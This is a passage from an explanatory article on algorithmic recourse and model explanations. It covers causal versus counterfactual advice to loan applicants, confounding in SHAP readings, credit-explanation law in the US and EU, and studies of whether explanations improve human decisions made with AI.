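U stands for everything else that affects the balance. Karimi and colleagues calculate the effect of a raise in three steps. They first find U from the applicant's present situation, which gives 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500. They then set the salary to its new value, say $85,000. Finally, they calculate the new balance, which is 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000. The total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough, instead of $25,000. The search repeats this calculation for different actions and picks the one that leads to approval with the least effort.

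Ignoring such links can also produce advice that fails. Karimi and colleagues imagine a rice grower who learns that a higher field would give a better yield. Moving the field uphill also lowers the temperature, which may cancel the gain. They prove that, in general, making the changes in a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to produce the input it describes only if none of the changed features affects any other feature.

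The causal view also makes it clearer what people can change. Applicants can't change their race. They can't directly set their credit score either, but it may rise if they pay off debts or earn more. A search for recommendations will miss these options if it treats the score as fixed, and will suggest a change applicants can't make directly if it treats the score as a free choice. Karimi and colleagues also distinguish actions that replace an existing process from those that add to it. Borrowing money from relatives, for instance, is an action that adds, because the applicant can go on saving from their salary as before.

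One test of the causal search used a few features of the German credit data. A 32-year-old man wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, and the model labelled him a risky customer. The nearest counterfactual would have required him to wait until he was 38. The causal search recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. For 50 rejected applicants, the standard counterfactual recommendations required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree.

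These costs come from a formula that adds up the changes relative to each feature's range, so they don't measure how much money or effort the changes would take for a real borrower. Karimi and colleagues also assumed which features affect which, and estimated the size of the effects by linear regression. If the assumed links are wrong, the recommended action may fail. The follow-up paper *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) addresses this problem probabilistically. Even with perfect knowledge of these links, the method searches for actions that would get the loan approved by the model, and such an action may leave the borrower no more likely to repay.

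### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give anyone they refuse the specific reasons for the refusal, in a document called an adverse-action notice. In practice, a lender that takes its reasons from SHAP values is usually explaining the applicant's score rather than the decision to refuse.

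Cheon and colleagues describe recourse as one of the purposes of these notices, along with exposing discrimination and correcting errors, but the law does not require lenders to tell applicants what would get them approved. The simple lender could comply by writing "length of credit history" without mentioning that another $6,000 in savings would have been enough.

In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, stated that lenders could not use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) added that lenders could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the reasons listed there did not match the real ones.

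The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (Federal Register, 2025). It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but said that it should not enforce or rely on the guidance during its review, and that it was reducing its own enforcement to what statutes require. The circulars interpreted the law, so withdrawing them did not repeal the duty to give reasons. Other federal and state regulators share many of the Bureau's enforcement responsibilities.

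The Bureau has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists changes to the rules on discrimination by effect, statements that discourage people from applying, and special-purpose credit programmes, but none to the rules on adverse-action notices.

One report, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), indicates that the Bureau has returned to its earlier position. It describes a Circular 2026-03 of 5 May 2026, which tells lenders that complex models do not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The report may be mistaken, because it is a trade column by the head of a company that sells risk-management services, and the circular's number and message closely match those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03. The Act and the regulation still bind lenders in either case.

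### The European duties

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that this was not a legally binding right to explanation. But the EU's highest court ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that people are entitled to an explanation.

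The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Under the ruling, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

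The right concerns automated decisions, but in this case it also applied to the prediction, because the company that had to explain itself had only assessed the customer's credit, while the operator had refused the contract. The Court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people the extent to which different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. "With $12,000 in savings you would have been approved" would provide that information, but a list of SHAP values would not. The Court presented this as one suitable way to explain a decision so that people can understand and challenge it. It did not require the different data to be something the person could achieve, so the ruling creates no right to recourse.

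Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions made partly by humans. It applies when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. An affected person who believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation has to explain the prediction only as far as it contributed to the decision, and it does not have to offer recourse. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

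It is less clear when people can start using this right. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July, and its most consequential change postpones the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems. For the uses that Article 86 covers, those obligations are delayed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

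Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those obligations, so it has arguably applied since August 2026. But it covers only systems classified as high-risk, and if the classification rules are also on hold, it does not yet apply to any system. Until December 2027, a refused applicant in the EU would do better to rely on the GDPR if the decision was automated.

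## Why the features behind a prediction may not change the outcome

An applicant who follows a lender's advice and gets the loan may still fail to repay it. The advice was about changing the model's output, but a doctor, a school or a company usually wants to change the event that the model predicts. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can mislead them, because the features a model relies on can include some that help predict the outcome but have no influence on it.

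### Observing a feature and changing it

Mario could make his repayments easier by spreading them over a longer term, but the lender's model rates longer loans as riskier. Suppose the model learned this from 1,000 past loans, half to customers with strong finances and half to customers with weak finances, but the lender did not record which customers were in which group.

| Finances | Term | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
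|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Short | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Strong | Long | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Weak | Short | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Weak | Long | 400 | 120 | 30% |

A long loan term makes default less likely for both kinds of customer. But the lender sees only that 16% of short loans and 25% of long loans ended in default. A model trained on the lender's records will correctly predict more defaults among customers with long terms, and a faithful explanation will list the long term as a reason for a high risk score.

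This is an example of confounding, in which a common cause affects both a feature and the outcome. Weak finances led customers to choose long terms and also led them to default. The notation of causal inference separates the two quantities involved. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of the outcome Y among cases where the feature X happens to be x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone intervenes and sets X to x. With Z for the customer's finances, the first is

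P(Y | X = x) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z | X = x)

and the second is

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

Both formulas sum over the values of Z and differ only in the last factor. Of the customers who chose long terms, 80% had weak finances, so the first formula gives 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%. If the lender gave everyone a long term, only half would have weak finances, and the second formula gives 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%. If it gave everyone a short term, 25% would default. In the records, customers with long terms defaulted more often than those with short terms, by 9 percentage points, but switching everyone from short to long terms would prevent 7.5 defaults per 100 loans.

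A feature can also predict an outcome because the outcome causes it. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) give the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how many hours they studied. The estimate may be good, but raising a student's grade will not change how long that student studied. According to *Feature salience* (2026), models and attribution methods usually cannot show whether a feature causes the outcome, results from it, or shares a cause with it, so people who know the subject have to decide.

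### When a forecast is enough

Some decisions can be made without knowing a causal effect. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella with someone in a drought who is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The first person needs to know only how likely rain is, while the second needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

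They write the payoff of a decision as π(X₀, Y), where X₀ is the action and Y the outcome. The benefit of a little more of the action is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct benefit of the action. An umbrella's direct benefit depends on whether it rains, so estimating it requires a prediction of Y. The second term is the benefit that comes from changing Y, which requires a causal estimate. The second term is zero for an umbrella because it doesn't affect the rain, and the first is zero for a rain dance because it has no direct benefit.

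Their real example concerns hip and knee replacements under Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. Doctors already know what the surgery does for patients who live, so they need only predict who will live. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery may have caused, and predicted deaths in the following eleven months. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. They calculated that giving this group's operations to eligible patients of ordinary risk would avoid 10,512 futile procedures a year, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

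A lender deciding whether to grant a loan on its usual terms is in much the same position as the person with the umbrella. Once it considers changing the terms, it needs to know what effect the change would have.

### Ten thousand simulated subscribers

Real data rarely show the true effects of features, so a causal reading of an explanation is hard to check. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues therefore simulated 10,000 customers of an invented company and set the true effects of the features themselves. The group, which includes economists at Microsoft and SHAP's creator, Scott Lundberg, trained an XGBoost model to predict from eight features who would renew a subscription, then plotted the SHAP values against the true effects.

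| Feature | Apparent effect on renewal | True effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Unmeasured confounder |
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive | Unmeasured confounder |
| Advertising | Positive | None | Overlap with measured causes |
| Sales calls | Weakly positive | More strongly positive | Effect shared with another feature |
| Economy | Positive | Positive | None: the feature is independent |

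The unmeasured confounder is how much a customer needs the product. Customers who need it more use it more, encounter more bugs and are more likely to report them, and they also tend to renew. In the simulation, encountering a bug slightly lowers the chance of renewal, and reporting it has no effect. A manager who read the SHAP plot as advice and added bugs would therefore slightly reduce renewals.

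Discounts look harmful because the sales staff offer the largest ones to customers who seem least interested. In the published code, going from no discount to the maximum of 50% raises an even chance of renewing to about 54%. An increase of one standard deviation in need raises the same chance to about 78%, before counting its indirect effects. Need is not one of the model's inputs, so a large discount acts as a sign of low need, which lowers the predicted chance of renewal by more than the discount's own small benefit raises it.

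In the advertising example, the data include everything relevant. The company spends more on advertising to heavy users and recently upgraded customers, who renew more often for reasons unrelated to the advertising. Advertising spending reflects both usage and upgrades in one number, so XGBoost, which is designed to keep models simple, uses it in place of those two real causes. The forecast is no worse, but the company could waste a lot of money on advertisements before noticing that they don't increase renewals.

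Sales calls help, partly because they lead to other interactions with the customer. The model also includes a count of all interactions, and attributes most of the effect to that count. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, the SHAP values came much closer to the true effect. The SHAP values for the economy were already accurate in the first model, because in the simulation the regional economy is unrelated to any other feature or to customers' need.

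### What double machine learning can correct

When the confounders are in the data, a company can adjust for them. Dillon and colleagues did this for advertising with double machine learning, which has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict advertising from the possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same features.
3. Test whether the errors of the first model predict the errors of the second.

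If aᵢ is customer i's advertising minus the predicted amount, and rᵢ is the customer's renewal (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability, the simplest estimate of the effect is the slope

θ = Σ aᵢrᵢ / Σ aᵢ²

If advertising works, customers who received more of it than their usage and upgrade date predict should also renew more often than those facts predict. In the simulation, they did not. The p-value was 0.85, meaning that if advertising had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 85% of the time. This doesn't prove that the effect is exactly zero, but it removes the reason to believe there is one. The method needs some variation in advertising that usage and upgrade date don't explain. If the company had set its spending by an exact formula based on those facts, every aᵢ would be zero and there would be nothing to compare.

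For discounts, the same method estimated a large negative effect, although the true effect is positive. The recorded features capture only part of a customer's need, so the variation in discounts that they don't explain is still related to the part of that need they miss. Data on more customers would not correct the estimate, because the error comes from a missing feature and not from chance.

The company could solve this by offering discounts at random, so that they no longer depend on need. If it can't do that, it might randomly email some customers to encourage them to try a feature, and use the difference in uptake to estimate the feature's effect. It could also compare customers just above and just below a cut-off for some offer, or regions that introduced a policy at different times. Each of these methods relies on variation unrelated to need.

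Choosing what to adjust for requires causal knowledge too. Adjusting for interactions would hide part of the benefit of sales calls. Dillon and colleagues advise adjusting when in doubt, because failing to adjust tends to make nonexistent effects appear. But Zhao and Hastie show that adjusting for a feature with two separate causes can create an association between those causes. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which a disease and a carbohydrate-rich breakfast both affect the same measurement. Among patients with equal readings, those who ate the breakfast are less likely to be ill, because the breakfast accounts for the reading. The breakfast therefore gets a negative attribution, even though it doesn't protect against the disease.

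### Forecasts and the choice of action

Even if we know every causal effect, we still have to find out which cause applies to a particular person. In *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, Liu, Barocas and colleagues ask when predicting the outcome helps with this. In their main example, a college wants more first-year students to return for a second year. Some students leave because they work too many hours at a job, and financial aid would help them. Others haven't mastered the calculus they need, and tutoring would help them.

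In the model, each student has hidden states, such as having enough time or knowing calculus, which together determine the outcome. The college can measure something about each student and then take one action for that student, at a cost. The value of a measurement is how much better the results are, after costs, when the college chooses the best action for each reading.

Suppose there are 160 students, and they return only if they have both enough time and enough calculus. Each condition fails for a quarter of the students, independently of the other. Then 90 students have both, 30 lack only time, 30 lack only calculus and 10 lack both. Suppose also that tutoring one student costs half as much as keeping a student is worth. The college could tutor the students that each of these measurements picks out:

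| What the college knows | Accuracy as a forecast | Students tutored | Students who stay as a result | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who will leave | 100% | 70 | 30 | −5 |
| Who fails a calculus test | 81% | 40 | 30 | +10 |
| Who lacks only calculus | 75% | 30 | 30 | +15 |

The perfect forecast is the least useful of the three. It identifies everyone in trouble but not what the trouble is, and the college would do better to tutor nobody than to tutor all 70. If tutoring and aid each cost a fifth of what a student is worth, the forecast has a net benefit of 16. But the other two measurements are then worth 28 each, because the college can also afford to give aid to everyone it doesn't tutor.

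Liu and colleagues prove a general version for states and outcomes that are either good or bad. A perfect forecast is the best single measurement only if there is a "sufficient action", one that would secure the good outcome for every person, whatever their hidden states. Without one, some other measurement is strictly better as long as the benefit of the good outcome outweighs the burden of the action. A second theorem shows that a set of measurements that includes the forecast can be improved by replacing the forecast, unless the forecast is redundant or there is a sufficient action in every group where the forecast affects the decision.

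These theorems describe what a college could measure in principle, but there may be no convenient test to identify the students who lack only calculus. The college must also know how the states determine the outcome. Liu and colleagues leave outcomes that are quantities, such as grades, to future work. A college that has only a forecast may still find it useful for deciding whom to talk to first.

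Explaining a forecast that a student will leave wouldn't necessarily help a college choose how to respond. If midterm grades predict departure well, a faithful explanation will give low midterm grades as the reason for the forecast. But a student may have low grades because they lack time to study or because they don't know enough calculus, and the model can predict departure without distinguishing between these causes.

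### Asthma patients at low risk

The best-known case of a correct prediction that would have led to a harmful decision comes from a mid-1990s pneumonia study, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* by Caruana, Lou and colleagues. Researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A system that learned readable rules found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

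The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did better than average. If the hospitals had used the model to decide whom to send home, these patients would have lost the care that kept them alive. Testing would not have caught the problem, since the test patients had received the same care and the asthma rule made predictions about them more accurate. For this reason, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* recommends judging such models by how treatment and outcomes change once doctors use them.

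Whether the rule is a mistake depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) notes in a talk that a model of this kind suits a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen under the usual care, but needs correcting before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

The case also shows how an explanation can help, since the researchers noticed the pattern only because they could read the rules. The most accurate models in the study were neural networks, and the researchers assumed that these had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected that error, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients because they could change its weight for asthma.

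Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 of the pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features, and was slightly more accurate than logistic regression or a random forest. Asthma again seemed to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. Doctors can delete or redraw any curve they don't believe.

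This success came from models that people can read directly, but a post-hoc explanation can raise the same kind of suspicion. In the subscriber example, the SHAP plots for bugs and discounts looked so odd that the analysts would have asked the sales staff about them. An error about advertising is harder to catch, because a manager expects advertising to work and would see the plot as confirmation. Explanations therefore help people notice surprising errors much more than plausible ones.

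### Raising a score without improving the outcome

The same problem affects advice to applicants. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), "gaming" means responding to a model in a way that changes its prediction but not the outcome. Mario would be gaming the lender's model if he borrowed money from his brother for a week to make his savings look larger.

König and colleagues tested how often recourse methods recommend gaming. In one simulation, an employer predicts applicants' programming skill from causes, such as a degree, and from signs, such as the number of changes they have saved on the code-sharing site GitHub. Counterfactual explanations and the causal recourse of Karimi and colleagues recommended only changes to the GitHub profile. Applicants who made these changes were accepted, but almost none became better programmers. Causal recourse failed even though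 it accounts for how features affect each other, because it still chose changes for their effect on the prediction rather than on skill.

König and colleagues instead search for the cheapest action a for which

P(Y = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 is the good outcome, x describes the applicant and γ is a chosen level of confidence. Their method told applicants to get a degree or gain experience. If the employer's model stays accurate after such actions and accepts anyone above a threshold t, the applicant's chance of acceptance is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, that is 90%.

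Recommendations that led applicants to really improve took more effort to follow than ordinary advice, but their effect lasted longer. When König and colleagues trained new models on the same data, the models accepted applicants who had really improved about as often as before, but rarely accepted those who had followed the ordinary advice. The experiments gave the method correct causal knowledge, which a real employer or lender seldom has.

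Gaming can also hurt people who don't take part. Suppose 100 applicants show $12,000 that they saved, and 14% of them default. Another 100 show $12,000 that they borrowed for a week, and 30% of them default. The combined default rate is 22%, which is above the lender's threshold of 17%, so after retraining its model on these applicants, the lender refuses everyone with $12,000, including those who saved it.

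*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies the cycle in which people respond to a lender's model, such as by opening unneeded credit card accounts to raise their credit scores, and the lender then retrains the model on those people. The paper proposes methods for finding a model that stays the same after this retraining. On a partly artificial loan dataset and on Taiwanese credit card records, these models did better than ones that ignored people's responses, and their advantage grew as the responses became stronger. However, the responses were simulated, and the method assumes that the lender knows how the features affect each other and the outcome.

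A lender who doesn't know which features affect repayment might find out by watching what happens when applicants change them to get approved. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) considers a decision maker in this position. If many applicants raise their savings balance and default as often as before, the balance predicted repayment but didn't affect it.

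Explanations that describe only the model still help people contest a decision. König and colleagues give the example of a visitor turned away from an event because the model links their country of origin to Covid.

### When a causal reading is justified

Zhao and Hastie noticed that a common way of plotting a black-box model uses the same formula as the adjustment for confounding. A partial dependence plot sets one feature to a chosen value for every case in the data, leaves the other features alone and averages the model's outputs. The result is an estimate of the feature's causal effect if three conditions hold:

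- the model predicts well;
- none of the other features is an effect of the one in question;
- the other features account for every common cause of that feature and the outcome.

If Mario's lender had recorded customers' finances, an accurate model would meet these conditions for the loan term, and the plot would show 25% for short terms and 17.5% for long ones. Random assignment also removes common causes, so a model trained on experimental data is easier to interpret. In the subscriber example, the economy met the conditions without an experiment, but few features are that independent.

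People have to judge the second and third conditions using knowledge from outside the model. Zhao and Hastie applied the plot to house prices and air pollution in 506 areas around Boston, after arguing that pollution was unlikely to cause any of the other features. The plot showed that prices hardly changed until pollution reached a fairly high level, and then fell. But they would not say whether pollution caused the fall or whether it was due to a confounder missing from the data.

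SHAP values are further from a causal effect than this plot, because they combine averages over many sets of features. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) concludes that a feature's Shapley value does not reflect its causal relationship with the outcome. Researchers can apply SHAP to a model built to estimate treatment effects, as *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) describes, but then the causal assumptions come from that model.

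*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. It found that 42.5% treated the explanations, which describe the model, as evidence about the world, such as what makes customers leave. The figure was 16.1% in leading journals.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often this goes wrong, using 81 simulated datasets with known relationships. On average, SHAP and LIME both did well at identifying the direction of a feature's effect and the order of importance, and SHAP did better. But in the worst datasets, LIME got the direction right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Correlation between features reduced accuracy the most. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them.

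This was a fairly easy test, because the simulated outcomes depended on features the models were given. Wang and colleagues found that explanations were more reliable when several equally accurate models agreed on them, especially about which features mattered most. Checking for agreement would not have helped with the discounts, because the confounder was missing from the data. Any accurate model trained on that data would have linked large discounts to a lower chance of renewal.

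## Whether explanations improve the decisions people make

Even when a decision requires only a forecast and not knowledge of causes, someone has to judge whether to believe that particular forecast. Participants in LIME's 2016 user studies judged whole models instead. Later experiments tested whether explanations help people with individual cases, and on average the explanations made little difference to the quality of people's decisions.

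### What an explanation can add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, start from an ideal reasoner. They define a decision by its possible actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a utility for each combination of action and state. Before acting, the reasoner sees some information, such as an X-ray and a model's prediction. The reasoner knows how often each piece of information occurs with each state, updates the probabilities correctly, and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

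In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy has a utility of 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it finds nothing, while doing no biopsy has a utility of 0.5. If 30% of patients have the disease, a biopsy has an expected utility of 0.3, so a doctor who knows nothing else should never do one, and gets a utility of 0.5 per patient.

Now suppose that 40% of patients have a symptom that raises the probability of disease to 0.6. For everyone else the probability is 0.1.

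| Patient | Share of patients | Utility of a biopsy | Utility of no biopsy | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the symptom | 40% | 0.6 | 0.5 | Biopsy |
| Without the symptom | 60% | 0.1 | 0.5 | No biopsy |

A doctor who uses the symptom gets 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54 per patient, so knowing about it is worth 0.04.

Suppose a doctor and a model both use a symptom to predict a disease, and an explanation lists the symptom as the reason for the model's high score. This can't help an ideal doctor who has examined the patient. An explanation that changes with the symptom reveals only whether the symptom is present, which the doctor already knows, and one that stays the same carries no information.

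No explanation computed from the features and the prediction can improve the decisions of ideal reasoners who already have both, because they could work out the explanation for themselves. Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about comparing sources of information. Even the prediction wouldn't help an ideal reasoner who has all of the model's inputs.

Anyone who expects an explanation to help therefore assumes that its readers fall short of this ideal. This is a safe assumption because nobody can extract everything an X-ray shows about a disease, or knows how often each combination of 20 features ended in default. In Mario's case, the loan officer could already see the figure of eight months' employment on the application form. An ideal officer would have spotted the error without help, but a real one may need an explanation.

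### Potential value and actual value

Guo and colleagues define three values of an explanation. The first two are upper limits on what it could achieve by helping people use the features, and the third is what it actually achieves.

- **Theoretic value:** R_X − R_∅, where R_X is the expected utility of an ideal reasoner who sees the features and R_∅ that of one who knows only the overall probabilities.
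- **Human-complementary value:** R_X − R_H, where R_H is the expected utility of an ideal reasoner who sees only the decisions that people make without the explanation.
- **Behavioural value:** B₁ − B₀, where B₁ is the average utility that real people achieve with the explanation and B₀ the average without it.

In the biopsy example, the theoretic value is 0.54 − 0.50 = 0.04. Suppose a real doctor overlooks the symptom in half of the patients who have it. The doctor does biopsies on 20% of patients and gets an average of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.52. An ideal reasoner who saw only these decisions could do no better, so the human-complementary value is 0.54 − 0.52 = 0.02. If an explanation helps the doctor notice half of the overlooked symptoms, the average rises to 0.53, and the behavioural value is 0.01.

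The behavioural value can also be negative. Compared with doing nothing, a biopsy gains 0.1 if the patient has the symptom and loses 0.4 if the patient doesn't. If an explanation leads to four more biopsies on patients with the symptom and one more on a patient without it, the gains and losses cancel out.

The behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value if people start out making worse decisions than someone who knows only the overall probabilities. A doctor who does a biopsy on everyone gets 0.30, and an explanation that stopped this would be worth at least 0.20. Guo and colleagues take such a result as a sign of a badly designed experiment, because telling the doctor how rare the disease is would have had the same effect.

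They also estimated these values from real chest X-rays and patient records, again with a utility of 0.5 for no biopsy. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline R_∅, so better use of the X-rays could make a substantial difference. The doctors' decisions were derived by applying a set of rules to radiology reports. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which suggests that these decisions contain hardly any useful information, but this may reflect the rules more than the doctors' skill.

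The researchers then looked at how much an ideal reasoner could learn from an explanation without seeing the X-ray. Similar past cases were more informative than LIME or SHAP, but all fell far short of 0.12. Most of the potential gain therefore depends on whether an explanation helps a doctor read the X-ray.

In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman, one of the three researchers, advises developers to check that the first two values are high before they test an explanation on people. Otherwise, when an experiment finds no benefit, nobody can tell whether the explanation was bad or the task left no room for improvement.

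### Two tasks with different results

Guo and colleagues applied this test to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. In the other, they judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The table shows how much explanations changed people's accuracy.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
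| Deceptive hotel reviews | Words highlighted by LIME | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Words highlighted at random | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Opinions of books | Four types | 0 to +1 | −1 to 2 |
| Opinions of beers | Four types | −2 to 0 | −3 to 1 |

People are bad at spotting deceptive reviews, so they had a lot to gain. But they can easily tell whether someone liked a book, and most of the explanations added almost no useful information to their own judgements. Guo and colleagues conclude that their method would have predicted the disappointing result before anyone ran the second experiment, but they reached this conclusion afterwards and from only two studies.

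The first experiment calls for caution because random highlighting produced most of the gain, even though it contains no information about which reviews are deceptive. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully, or made the AI seem more credible, so that they followed it more often. If the AI was more accurate than they were, following it more often would have raised their accuracy even if they learned nothing from the highlighted words.

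In a third test, the explanation itself contained the relevant information. A language model standing in for people judged whether another language model's training data had included toxic comments, using a list of features found inside that second model. An ideal reasoner needed only the three most important features to do almost as well as possible. The judge's accuracy rose by 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five, well short of what the features allowed. Because the judge was a language model, this result isn't evidence about human readers.

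### Averages over hundreds of comparisons

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone and how well they performed together. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so the 106 experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, which Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe as 370 studies.

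The effect sizes are values of Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Explanations hardly changed either result:

| Condition | Effect sizes | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
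|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 228 | +0.65 | −0.21 |
| Explanation | 142 | +0.62 | −0.25 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference either, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less effort into explanations and confidence displays.

This is the broadest evidence on the question, but it compares experiments that had different tasks and participants. It also treats all explanations alike. Results varied enormously between experiments, so an average near zero could mean that explanations help in some settings and do harm in others. The evidence does rule out that adding an explanation generally improves decisions by much.

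Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. When people were better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. One research team used the same set-up for several tasks. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If so, an explanation would have to give people some of the expertise they lack, which a list of feature weights seldom does.

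The same researchers now run a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). This time, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people alone (p = 0.002).

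This result is more favourable than the one from 2024, but it is weak evidence that explanations work. Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory, did not correct for the number of factors they examined, and warn that studies with explanations may differ from those without in other ways. They report the larger gain only when comparing people assisted by AI with people working alone, and people can improve on that measure just by following the AI more.

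### Following advice more often

An explanation can increase both people's accuracy and their over-reliance on an AI without making them any better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases and a person in 60%, and the person takes the AI's answer in a random half of cases. The person's decisions are then right in 70% of cases, and they accept wrong advice in 10% of all cases. If an explanation leads the person to take the AI's answer every time, accuracy rises to 80%, but they accept wrong advice twice as often, in 20% of cases.

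For this reason, Hullman objects in another blog post to the usual practice of counting every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Someone who follows the AI after correctly judging that it is more likely to be right has made a good decision, even if the advice proves wrong. In the calculation above, always following the AI is the best policy for a person who can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Experimenters therefore need to measure the quality of decisions as well as how often people follow wrong advice.

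*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw the recommendations with a written rationale. According to an earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), the innovations were entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, and the evaluators were 72 experts and 156 members of its community.

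Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations than those without it, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI, one of which also saw written rationales, made better decisions than the group without. The rationales made people follow the recommendations more often but did not further improve their decisions, and Lane and colleagues saw signs that they led people to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

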